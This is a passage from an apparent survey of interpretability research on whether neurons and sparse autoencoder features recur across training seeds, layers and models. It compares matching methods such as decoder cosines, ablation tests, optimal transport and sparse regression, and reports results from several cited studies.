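*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same threshold to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, and sets the outputs of both shared and other neurons to zero. Zeroing a neuron's output tests whether the neuron matters in its own network, but not whether its match in another network could replace it.

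### Dictionary features across seeds

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the directions a network uses, so one might expect their dictionary features to recur more reliably than neurons. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activations.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. The autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the two autoencoders, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

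Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoders. The share was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Many unmatched features still had clear interpretations, so a single autoencoder probably misses some interpretable features.

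*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in a reference autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a match, meaning a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the reference feature. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of them, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

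The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to agree. The percentages also depend on the threshold of 0.7, since fewer features count as stable at a higher threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, got almost the same matched features whether they matched features one-to-one or paired each feature with its closest match.

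They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, few of these autoencoders' features were stable, so the agreement in the trained model must depend on something the model learned. Scores for automatically generated explanations showed this difference less clearly, and could be high even for features of the random model.

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions doesn't take their activations into account. It misses equivalent features that have different directions, and it can match features that add the same direction on different inputs, even though neither feature's activation determines the other's. Comparing encoder weights too makes these false matches less likely, but it doesn't help find the missed pairs.

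### Rechecking matches by ablation

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect on the network. He used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. He removed a feature's contribution from one layer, separately removed the contribution of its match in another autoencoder, and compared how each removal changed the network's output. The output error is the squared distance between the two changes divided by the squared size of the first, summed over 500 images. A pair passes if this error is at most 0.25.

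He trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting:

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

The matches still held on 500 new images, where 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed. When Li kept the trained features but shuffled the pairs, none of 4,608 passed. Another check showed that decoder cosines can be very misleading. Li copied each autoencoder, kept every decoder direction, and reassigned the encoder weights among the features. Every decoder cosine was then exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

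The test is stricter than recoding-equivalence about strength. A match with half the effect of the original has an error of 0.25 and just passes. One with a third of the effect has an error of 0.44 and fails, although multiplying it by three would recover the original. Two equivalent features with very different directions would also fail. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but the pairs that failed may still have carried the same information.

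A cheaper check compares what the two features add to the layer itself. Let c be the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ the cosine between their activations across inputs, and r the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The error at the layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

This error is small only if the features have similar directions, activation patterns and strengths. A rule that predicted a pass whenever the error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the two cosines. Li added the error rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better on a second sample of features. At least one pair still differed at the output on new images, with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, so later parts of a network can amplify a small difference between two features.

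### Across layers and across models

Decoder directions are harder to compare across layers, because the same concept can have a different direction in each layer. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) instead compare the contexts in which features are most active. They take the tokens on which each feature responds most strongly and weight each token by the strength of the response. The distance between two features is the smallest total distance that weight must move to turn one weighted set of tokens into the other. The distance between two tokens depends on how different the network's activations for them are in a chosen reference layer.

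To test this, they sampled 100 matches, and a language model judged whether captions of the two features were similar. The table gives the percentage that it judged similar, with the best result from methods that compare decoder directions:

| Layers | GPT-2, contexts | GPT-2, directions | Gemma-2-2B, contexts | Gemma-2-2B, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring | 68% | 66% | 59% | 20% |
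| Middle and last | 23% | 22% | 34% | 11% |
| First and last | 17% | 12% | 35% | 8% |

Similar captions are weak evidence of equivalence. Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches and measured how well the model then predicted text, but this test could hardly distinguish good matches from bad ones. For neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2B, the prediction loss was between 2.7477 and 2.7480 for every method, even though the share of matches judged similar ranged from 17% to 59%.

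Their distance doesn't change if a feature's activations are multiplied by a positive number. But it uses only the strongest responses, so it misses pairs in which one feature is active exactly when the other is not. It can also match two features that are never active on the same token, if their tokens produce similar activations in the reference layer. Such features have related meanings, but neither determines the other.

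Shared starting weights may also cause matches between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match features across adjacent layers by their directions. The Gemma results in the table come from the same collection, so a shared seed is not always enough to make directions match well.

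The cosine between two directions is undefined when the models have different widths, because the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers have to compare activations on the same inputs instead, which Gurnee and colleagues note is difficult when language models tokenize text differently. Another approach, which Li attributes to Thasarathan and colleagues, is to train one autoencoder on several vision models at once. Its features correspond across the models by construction, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the models learned the same features independently.

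Researchers also disagree about what agreement between models would mean. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) took the recurrence of features across models as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. Paulo and Belrose conclude from the differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model really uses.

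### When one unit matches several

All these searches compare single units, so they can miss information that one network keeps in one unit and another spreads over several. Suppose a unit X takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and a second network has two binary neurons, b1 and b2, such that X = 2b1 + b2. The distance is in bits:

| Compared with X | Information distance | Rajski distance | NMI | Correlation |
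|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| b2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| (b1,b2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | not defined |

Together, b1 and b2 are equivalent to X, but neither neuron is equivalent to it alone. One-to-one matching would pair X with b1 and leave b2 unmatched or paired with an unrelated unit. X also correlates more strongly with b1, which makes b1 look more informative, although each neuron carries exactly one bit about X. Swapping X's values 2 and 3 reduces its correlation with b2 to 0, but b2 still carries one bit about X.

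Feature splitting, in which several specific features replace a general one as a dictionary grows, creates a similar problem. Bricken and colleagues observed it when they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512-neuron layer. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, and a larger dictionary splits it into k features that divide those inputs equally. Each part has a correlation of about 1/√k with the original, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. A correlation threshold of 0.7 would therefore miss a three-way split, even though the sum of the parts is an exact copy of the original. The individual parts can't be recovered from the original, because it is the same whichever part is active.

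The split can also be uneven. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion", so a researcher would need both features to identify all the words that start with L.

Testing every possible group takes too much computation. If each network has 10,000 units, each unit in the first network has to be tested against about 50 million pairs in the second, for a total of about 500 billion tests. For groups of three, the total is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵. Researchers therefore use methods that build groups without testing every combination.

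Sparse regression predicts a unit in one network from all the units in the other, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Li and colleagues found that an average of 4.7 units could predict a conv1 unit, and 2.5 a conv2 unit, almost as accurately as using every unit. In the next three layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty.

They also clustered units from two networks together, using correlations within and between the networks. One cluster in conv2 contained four units from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects. A one-to-one match would have left one of the four without a counterpart. Clusters built from correlations are only candidates, so a researcher still has to test whether each network's units in a cluster determine the other's.

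Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that sets of features span. A few directions from one autoencoder's unstable features captured another autoencoder's unstable features almost as well as the second autoencoder's own main directions did. In artificial data, they placed 20 true features in a two-dimensional subspace. Autoencoders recovered that subspace, but individual features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each training run can produce a different set.

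In GPT-2, however, the unstable features span a large subspace. Its effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of the layer's total. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. Two sets of features can also span the same subspace even if the activations of one set don't determine those of the other.

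Li tested groups more directly by trying to replace one feature with several from another autoencoder. One method added up to eight features one at a time, choosing the one that most reduced the error at each step. The other, ridge regression, fitted a weighted sum of all the features. The number of replacements that passed the output test barely rose:

| Setting | Single match | Up to eight features | Weighted sum of all features |
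|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

If most matches failed because a feature had split into a few parts, adding those parts back together should have repaired many of the matches. These results suggest that simple splitting was not the main cause in the vision networks, though the language models in the other studies may differ.

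Both methods only add features together, so they can't detect non-linear combinations such as the earlier code e, which b1 and b2 determine only together. Neither bit alone shares any information with e, so in a search that adds one unit at a time, neither would be a better first choice than an unrelated unit.
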